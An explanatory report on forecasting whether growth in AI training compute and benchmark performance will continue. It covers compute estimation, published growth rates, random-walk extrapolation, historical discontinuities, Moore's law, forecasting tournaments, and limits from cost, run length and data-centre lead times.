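# Forecasting whether AI's compute and benchmark trends will continue: base rates and question design

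## The trends, and how a forecast about them is made

AI trend forecasters estimate, as a probability or a range, whether the measured growth of artificial intelligence will continue at its past rate. They focus mostly on training compute and performance. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do while a model learns from data. Researchers track performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and performance has risen alongside it. Forecasts of these trends matter outside research because the EU's AI Act ties reporting duties to compute thresholds, and companies commit to large data centres about two years before they open.

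### Measuring training compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total used to train its final version, excluding abandoned experiments and serving users afterwards. Older papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Developers often keep the figure to themselves, and outsiders have to reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, describes two main ways. The preferred one counts operations. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in word fragments called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four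 more. Hence the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30 percent utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The two methods can agree closely. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

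That check needs details that many developers no longer publish. When they are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models with similar scores needed. Anyone studying how compute affects benchmark scores has to exclude those estimates, because using them would make the reasoning circular.

Epoch AI also grades its compute estimates by confidence. The 90 percent range is a factor of three either way for "confident" estimates, ten for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones, which include the estimate for GPT-4. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals more than two years. A forecast of when the compute record (the largest publicly known run) will pass some threshold is therefore subject to this error as well as to uncertainty about the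 future.

### Growth rates and their history

Writers quote compute growth as a yearly multiplier, as orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. If compute multiplies by g each year, it grows by log10(g) OOM per year and doubles every 12 × log(2) / log(g) months. For g = 5, that is 0.7 OOM per year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Growth over three years |
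|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 16× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 64× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1,000× |

The best-known early estimate came from OpenAI, which found in 2018 that the compute used in prominent training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. (OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5 months, which is what AI Impacts recorded.) Before 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips.

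Later estimates were lower. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown 4.1× a year since 2010 for notable models, meaning those with many citations, a record result, historical importance or wide use. For frontier models, which it defined as the ten largest at any given time, it estimated growth of 5.3× a year over the whole period but only 4.2× a year after about 2018.

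Part of the gap between OpenAI's figure and these comes from two game-playing systems of 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) notes that they used over ten times the compute of any earlier system, and that nothing of similar size followed until 2020. OpenAI's series ended with them, which made its trend line steeper. They have the opposite effect on later analyses. Including both lowers Epoch AI's rate for the years after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×.

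Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90 percent range of 4× to 6× a year. The largest training run in that summary is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary is older than Epoch AI's pages on data centres, so Epoch AI may have added a larger run to its database since.

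If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. If no such run is on record, growth may have slowed, or developers may not have disclosed the run. Nondisclosure is a serious possibility because in 2024 Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed another 86 that might be above it, but they lacked the details to tell.

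### Compute, scaling laws and performance

"The trend" can mean the growth of compute, the relation between compute and a model's errors, or the growth of measured ability. Any one of these can stop while the others continue.

Compute growth can be measured in several ways. Training runs have grown because developers use more chips, better chips and longer runs, though Epoch AI estimates that run length will reach an economic limit around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

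Scaling laws relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers fit them to many training runs, usually as the power law loss = E + A × C^(−α), where C is compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the loss above E, and another tenfold increase would remove 11 percent of what was left. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for the general finding that more compute improves performance. A scaling law and the growth of compute are separate trends, and either could end while the other continues. The same drop in loss also does not always produce the same gain in benchmark scores.

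Benchmark scores stop at 100 percent, which makes trends hard to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this limit by combining many benchmarks into one arbitrary scale. As Globaia explains, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year.

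So measured ability sped up while the fitted growth in training compute stayed near 5×. Grok 4 shows that more compute doesn't guarantee greater ability, either. It scored 146.9 on the index, while OpenAI's o3-pro had scored 147.5 a month earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Some analysts therefore prefer effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

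METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may finish much sooner. The tasks are mostly software work. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates amount to about 3.6×, 7× and 17× a year, so an extrapolation depends heavily on the starting date. As of May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long.

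### From a trend to a forecast

The simplest forecast is trend extrapolation, which continues the past growth rate with a range that widens over time. Epoch AI does this for the ECI. It refits a straight line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, then adds the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line. For 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176. That range is about ten points wide, compared with eight in June 2026, when the fitted data end. It accounts for uncertainty about where the line runs, but not for the trend speeding up or slowing down.

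Forecasters use base rates to estimate the chance that a trend will bend. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and the set of cases is called the reference class. If eight of ten technology trends that had lasted six years continued for another two, the base rate of continuation would be 80 percent, but a different set of ten trends might give 50 percent.

A bend can take several forms. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate, an acceleration is a lasting rise, and a break is a sudden, lasting change in the rate or level. In the invented figures below, the compute record starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold in the first year in every case, and the cases differ after that.

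| Record, in units of 10^26 FLOP | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues at 5× | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Slowdown to 2.5× | 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 31 |
| Acceleration to 10× | 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Break: one year without growth, then 5× again | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

In the break case, the old growth rate returns, but the record stays permanently at a fifth of what the old trend implied. The slowdown is harder to detect, because after a year at the lower rate the record is half of what the trend implied, and that gap is smaller than the error on even a "confident" compute estimate.

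The word "lasting" also rules out brief departures from the trend. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the fitted line had reached 164.5. A record that is slightly below the line for two months, but still inside the 90 percent range, is ordinary scatter.

Statisticians check whether a trend has changed by fitting different curves to the same data. Epoch AI compared a single exponential with one whose growth rate changes at some date and one whose level also jumps at that date, penalising the more flexible curves. For the ten largest models, both alternatives scored better than the single exponential in all 1,000 resampled datasets, and the change came around 2018. For all notable models together, neither alternative reliably scored better.

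### Platforms, panels and tournaments

Much of the forecasting happens on public platforms. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a number or a date, and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines these forecasts into a community median that gives recent ones more weight. In its simplified example, three users say 80, 60 and 20 percent, so the median is 60. When the user at 60 withdraws, the median falls to 50, midway between the other two forecasts, though neither has changed. For a numerical question, the community median is the value with half of the combined probability on each side.

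A prediction market's forecast comes instead from the price at which people trade shares in an outcome. GJ Open is another crowd forecasting site without trading, where users can post their reasoning for others to challenge, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

Forecasting platforms use scoring rules that reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely can expect 28 points for entering 80 percent but only 21 for entering 90, because the extra penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the extra gain if it does. A tournament applies such scores to a set of questions on one theme and pays prizes. Metaculus ranks entrants by how much they outperform one another, and often hides the community median at first so that nobody can copy it. People with a proven record of accuracy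 in earlier tournaments are known as superforecasters.

An expert panel instead selects its members for their knowledge of the subject. The organisers ask everyone the same questions and report the median answer, often with the spread and the reasons people gave. Many of the questions concern distant years, so a panel may publish forecasts long before anyone can score them.

All of these methods depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the wording failed to provide for them. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. Question writers often assume, without saying so, that a data source will keep its method, but methods for measuring AI often change. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon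 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A question on whether that model's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved No on the old suite and Yes on the new one.

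## The view that the trend should be extrapolated

The case for extrapolating the past growth rate rests mostly on the method's track record. Researchers have tested it on decades of data from other technologies, so they have a fair idea of how wrong it usually is. The method also doesn't require an opinion about each cause of growth, such as chip prices, budgets and engineering. A forecaster who examines these causes one by one tends to see the obstacles before anyone has found ways around them.

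Defenders of extrapolation accept that trends end. They hold that a forecast should start from the past rate, about fivefold growth a year for training compute, and depart from it only with evidence about that particular trend.

### A random walk with drift

A statistical version of the idea comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They studied the falling cost of technologies, but the same model can describe anything that grows or shrinks by a roughly constant percentage. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

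y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks average zero and have standard deviation σ. For training compute, with logarithms to base 10, both μ and σ are in OOM.

The more common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each departure from it as temporary, which is roughly what Epoch AI does for its capabilities index. If the compute record ends a year at half its trend value, a forecaster using the fitted line expects later runs to make up the loss, while one using the random walk expects growth to resume from the lower level. Shocks therefore accumulate in the random walk, and its forecast range widens even if the drift is known exactly.

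In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, by averaging the last m yearly changes. That estimate has variance σ²/m. Over τ years the error in it grows τ-fold, which adds σ²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast, while the future shocks add σ²τ. Together:

error variance τ years ahead = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks for horizons shorter than m years, and from not knowing the growth rate for longer ones.

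Farmer and Lafond tested this on cost data for technologies as different as transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 of 66 series that showed statistically significant improvement. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous six years of data (five yearly changes). This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that one slow year makes another more likely. When they added a parameter for persistence, the predicted errors were close to the actual ones at nearly every horizon. But they chose its value (0.63) to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit. A weighted average of the estimates from individual technologies was only 0.25.

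Some of the other results matter for AI. Forecasts generally improved as the window of past data lengthened from 4 years to 16. Several clear breaks in trend in the data did not ruin the forecasts overall. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but the difference could have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

There are reasons to discount the result a little. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each one's full history, so they could have excluded a technology whose progress later reversed. They also studied unit costs, whereas the size of a training run depends on how much a company decides to spend. No technology in the sample improved as fast as AI compute has grown. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, or 0.36 OOM, compared with 0.70 for compute.

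### An illustrative forecast for compute

This example uses an illustrative drift of 0.70 OOM a year, σ = 0.4 and m = 6. With this drift and σ, growth lies between 2× and 12.6× in about two years out of three. A σ of 0.4 is plausible because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, and extrapolating their two fitted curves to fivefold annual growth gives σ of about 0.3 and 0.5 OOM.

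Over two years the median forecast is 1.40 OOM, or 25×. The error variance is 0.16 × (2 + 4/6) = 0.427, so the standard deviation is 0.65 OOM. Growth of 8× is 0.90 OOM, which is 0.76 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of less than 8× growth is 22 percent under a normal distribution.

| Growth over two years | Simple formula | With persistent shocks and fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
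| Less than 2× | 5% | 11% |
| Less than 8× | 22% | 28% |
| Less than 32× | 56% | 55% |

The right-hand column applies two corrections from the same paper: the 0.63 persistence parameter, and Student's t distribution, which accounts for σ being estimated from only a few years of data. They have the largest effect on the extreme outcome, doubling its probability.

The 90 percent range under the simple formula runs from about 2× to 300×, so an extrapolator who takes that range seriously is making a modest claim. Growth of 8× or less in two years, or at most 2.8× a year, would be disappointing, but it would happen more than one time in five even with the underlying drift unchanged. On its own, such a period would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The formula also has a small flaw, in that it gives a 1 or 2 percent chance that the compute record shrinks, which a record cannot do.

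### Time or effort

In Farmer and Lafond's model, progress comes with the passage of time. Such a model may forecast well even if it is wrong about the cause. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found this when it compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced. The others used annual production or combinations of these variables.

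Wright's law produced the best forecasts. Moore's law was almost as accurate, though the gap widened somewhat at long horizons. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the laws. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Moore's law and Wright's law usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

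The two laws perform alike because cumulative production also tends to grow exponentially. If production grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−kt), then cost equals production to the power −k/g, which is Wright's law. The laws' predictions would differ only if production's growth rate changed, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to distinguish the laws.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. These data cannot show what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth slowed, so anyone who extends the time-horizon trend to 2030 is probably also assuming that compute will keep growing at the same rate.

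Nagy and colleagues caution, however, that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for short periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

A random walk of this kind would almost never produce a single step worth decades of ordinary growth. The research group AI Impacts looked for such steps in 38 historical trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each step by how many years early the advance came. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

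The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Many of these were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. They include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained such a jump.

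That 32 percent is not a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. The group calls its result a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to AlexNet, had a discontinuity of ten years or more, although the image-recognition comparison used only two years of earlier competition results.

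The study is also hard to apply to compute because it measures jumps in years of progress. If compute grows fivefold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about ten million. At that rate, even a tenfold jump like AlphaGo Zero's equals only 1.4 years of progress, and a hundredfold jump equals less than three. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the next compute record even if no jump were large enough for AI Impacts to count.

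Whether a trend jumps also seems to depend on what it measures. Jumps of a century or more of progress occurred in 11 of 16 trends for product features such as ship size or building height, and in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Training compute looks more like ship size, since a determined buyer can pay for a bigger run. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers the possibility that AI will resemble big ships and buildings, and notes that building height followed the underlying technology very poorly.

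All of these jumps were upward, because the definition counts only progress that arrives early. The study therefore gives no base rate for slowdowns, though some of its cases include long pauses. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years, or a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty. Other jumps were followed by faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it.

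### Moore's law and its predicted ends

The most cited precedent is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Experts have announced its end many times, and Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end was "always 10 years away", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, people predicted the end of optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, in 1977 and again in 1986, but chipmakers were still using it in 2014. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson defended the law in *Scientific American* in 1996, and later scored himself 38 to 0 against such predictions, according to Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*.

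In these failures, informed people erred towards pessimism because engineers could describe each barrier in detail, while the eventual solution did not exist yet. AI compute may well be in a similar position.

The 38-to-0 tally is weak statistical evidence, though, because every prediction that a trend will end soon is wrong until the trend ends. The tally mostly reflects how many sceptics made predictions. Moore's law is also a selected example, since it is famous because it lasted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* raises the possibility that it lasted more because of the special properties of silicon than because of any general rule about technology.

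The law's survival also depends partly on how it is defined. Gordon Moore described a doubling every year in 1965, then changed it to every two years in 1975. That halved the growth rate in OOM terms, which would count as a slowdown on any question about the rate, but the law kept its name. Recent predictions of its end have been just as hard to settle. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) reports that Robert Colwell of the US defence research agency DARPA gave 2020 as the earliest date for the law's end and allowed that it might be 2022. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive said the law was dead and Intel's said it wasn't, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.

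The closely related trend in processor clock speeds did stop. Speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, and in April 2002 Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast 30 GHz by 2010. But chips ran into limits on power and heat. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, and ten years later standard commercial processors had not reached twice that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Extrapolating from 2002 worked well for transistor counts but failed badly for the clock speeds of the same chips.

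### Forecasters against simple rules

Extrapolation is a sensible default if the alternatives are no more accurate, even if it isn't very accurate itself. The best direct test comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

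Individual forecasters failed to beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

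The mix of questions helps to explain this. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen. If ten independent events each have a 3 percent chance, there is a 74 percent chance that none occurs, and in that case a rule that gives them all zero outscores a forecaster who correctly says 3 percent. Exposing the rule's overconfidence would take a much longer list of questions. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly. If a quantity changes by 2 percent a year, either rule will be close to the answer after two years, and human judgement can add more error than it can remove.

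Training compute changes often and quickly. If it grows fivefold a year, the no-change rule would be wrong by a factor of 25 after two years, so only extrapolation is worth considering of the two rules. The pooled result also covers many subjects, so it is rather indirect evidence about AI. The participants did err in a suggestive pattern, underestimating progress on AI benchmarks and overestimating it in climate technology. For example, superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

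Results from elsewhere are similar. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves, the family that includes Wright's law, predicted energy costs more accurately than experts did. Foresight, a forecasting journal, reports that surprisingly few entrants in a 2024 competition beat a model that predicts no change.

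### Which years, and which series

The most serious objection to extrapolation is that the forecaster makes the important choices before calculating anything. The table below changes only the growth rate, using published estimates that cover different years and models. It keeps σ at 0.4 and m at 6, as in the earlier example.

| Basis for the growth rate | Rate per year | Median over two years | Chance of less than 8× |
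|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 10× | 100× | 5% |
| Epoch AI, language models since 2020 | 5× | 25× | 22% |
| Epoch AI, frontier models after about 2018 | 4.2× | 18× | 30% |
| The same, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3× | 11× | 42% |

Two unusual systems can move the probability from 30 to 42 percent. The random-walk estimate of drift is especially sensitive to such systems because it averages the yearly changes, and that average depends only on the first and last values in the window. Extrapolations of measured ability vary even more. METR's three growth rates for the time horizon differ only in their starting year, but they imply increases of about 13×, 49× and 290× over two years.

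The partial answer from Farmer and Lafond's results is to use the longest window available. For frontier models since 2010 that gives 5.3× a year, close to the 5× for language models since 2020, so the fivefold default does not depend on one starting date. But a long window helps only if the process has stayed the same, and Epoch AI's test found a change around 2018 in the ten largest models. A forecaster who can't decide should average over the candidate rates. Giving equal weight to 5× and 3.3× puts the chance of less than 8× at about 32 percent. The formula for the error range does not include uncertainty about which window to use, so published ranges that rely on one window are too narrow.

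Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships when it expected linear or exponential growth, and none when it fitted a hyperbola. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off, to the spread of 120 technologies from canals to mobile phones. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and with diffusion at only 5 percent. Those were all mature technologies, so the researchers knew that each curve had levelled off. Nobody knows the ceiling for training compute, and an S-curve looks much like an exponential in its early years.

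The problem remains when forecasters replace the trend with a model of its causes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a revision to a detailed model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters' median date for fully automated coding moved by roughly three to five years from their April 2025 estimate, and changes to the model accounted for more of that shift than new data did.

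## The view that growth in compute must slow

Critics of extrapolation point out that a training run's compute is the product of several factors, chiefly the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Each factor has a limit that forecasters can estimate. For example, spending determines how many chips a company can buy or rent. If one factor stops growing, compute grows more slowly unless another starts growing faster. Twenty more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute of the largest training run by about 10^14, so the dispute is about when growth will slow.

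### Two early predictions

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when the trend that OpenAI had just published would become unaffordable. The calculation needs the current cost of the largest experiment, a ceiling on what anyone would pay, and the speed at which the cost approaches that ceiling:

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ (growth of compute − growth of compute per dollar, both in OOM a year)

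Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. Compute was growing tenfold roughly every year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that spending rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the ceiling on a government's spending at $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, about what the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Spending would have to grow by 4.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) to reach that ceiling, which would take five to six years. A company's ceiling was $20 billion, close to the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google, and spending would reach it in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that cut costs a thousandfold might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years. Carey's conversion treats 0.97 years per OOM as 0.97 OOM per year, and correcting it brings the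 dates forward by a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. OpenAI's trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the trend continued, one training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme (as a share of GDP) by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, because by December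 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

Both papers were right that the trend would end, but it ended before reaching either paper's ceiling. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend implied 20,000, and they suspected that the slowdown had already begun. Grok 4 used 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, about what their trend line implied for autumn 2022, but it arrived nearly three years later.

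So the growth rate was the assumption that failed. The budget ceilings also look too low, at least for companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), although that covers all its work, not a single experiment. But an error in the ceiling matters much less than one in the growth rate. In Carey's calculation, a ceiling ten times higher delays the limit by little more than a year. Replacing OpenAI's growth rate with 5× a year moves the private limit from 3.5–4.5 years away to 5–7 years away. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* kept the argument that growth far above Moore's law can't last, but changed the doubling time to six months.

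### What the growth consists of

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that leading systems gained 1.6× a year in number of chips and 1.6× in performance per chip, which together increased their compute 2.6× a year. Their hardware cost rose 1.9× a year and their power needs 2.0×, so compute per dollar improved about 1.35× a year and compute per watt about 1.28×. The rest of the growth in compute came from spending more money and using more electricity.

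Growth of 2.6× is too slow to produce fivefold growth in training compute, even with longer runs, but the largest training systems grew faster. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones due at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and gets 3.55× a year. Multiplying that by 1.4× for longer runs gives almost 5×. The agreement is partly luck, since the post compares only two dates, but it gives a usable split between larger systems and longer runs.

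The table removes one source of growth at a time. The third row uses the growth of the world's AI computing capacity over the past year, which Epoch AI put at 2.6× in November 2026.

| What still grows | Training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Everything except run length | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| Only in line with world capacity | 2.6× | 2.4 years |
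| Only compute per dollar | 1.35× | 7.7 years |

The last row describes a situation that is years away. If yearly spending stopped rising tomorrow, companies would still add chips faster than they retired them for some years. Even 1.35× may be too high for the long run, because some of the gain in chip speed came from using less precise numbers. Lohn and Musser warned in 2022 that developers could reduce precision only so far before models got worse.

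### Run length

Training run length is the factor closest to its limit. According to an Epoch AI analysis of 38 models, the length of training runs for frontier language models grew about 1.4× per year after 2020, with a 90 percent range of 1.3× to 1.5×.

A developer with a fixed release date can train for longer only by starting earlier, which means committing to older algorithms and chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and compute per dollar 1.35×. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate. Its 90 percent range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the current pace, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with a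 range from August 2025 to September 2029.

This is a soft limit. With the same numbers, a 12-month run delivers only 6 percent less effective compute than the ideal one while using 40 percent more raw compute, so a developer could still set a compute record with a run that long. Faster research would shorten the ideal run, to less than six months if algorithms improved 6× a year. Training compute could then grow more slowly because AI was progressing faster.

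Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. At the rates since 2020, the share is closer to a fifth, measured in orders of magnitude. If runs stop getting longer, developers can compensate by using more chips, and Epoch AI thinks they can add newly bought chips to a run already in progress. Growth in compute would then depend more on construction.

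### Bigger clusters take longer to build

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) estimate that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Their estimates rise with the size of the investment:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
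| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because investors don't know how much AI will earn. Few would fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold one, check the revenue and then decide whether to fund more, and longer lead times delay each of these decisions. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025 at over $15 billion, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they expect it around 2035. The size of this delay is debatable. A trillion dollars is 1.8 orders of magnitude above $15 billion, so adding one year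 per order of magnitude gives a delay of about two years. They reach five by letting the delays accumulate, and they allow that the effect on lead times may be half as large. They also mention a counterexample, xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build when similar projects typically take one to two years.

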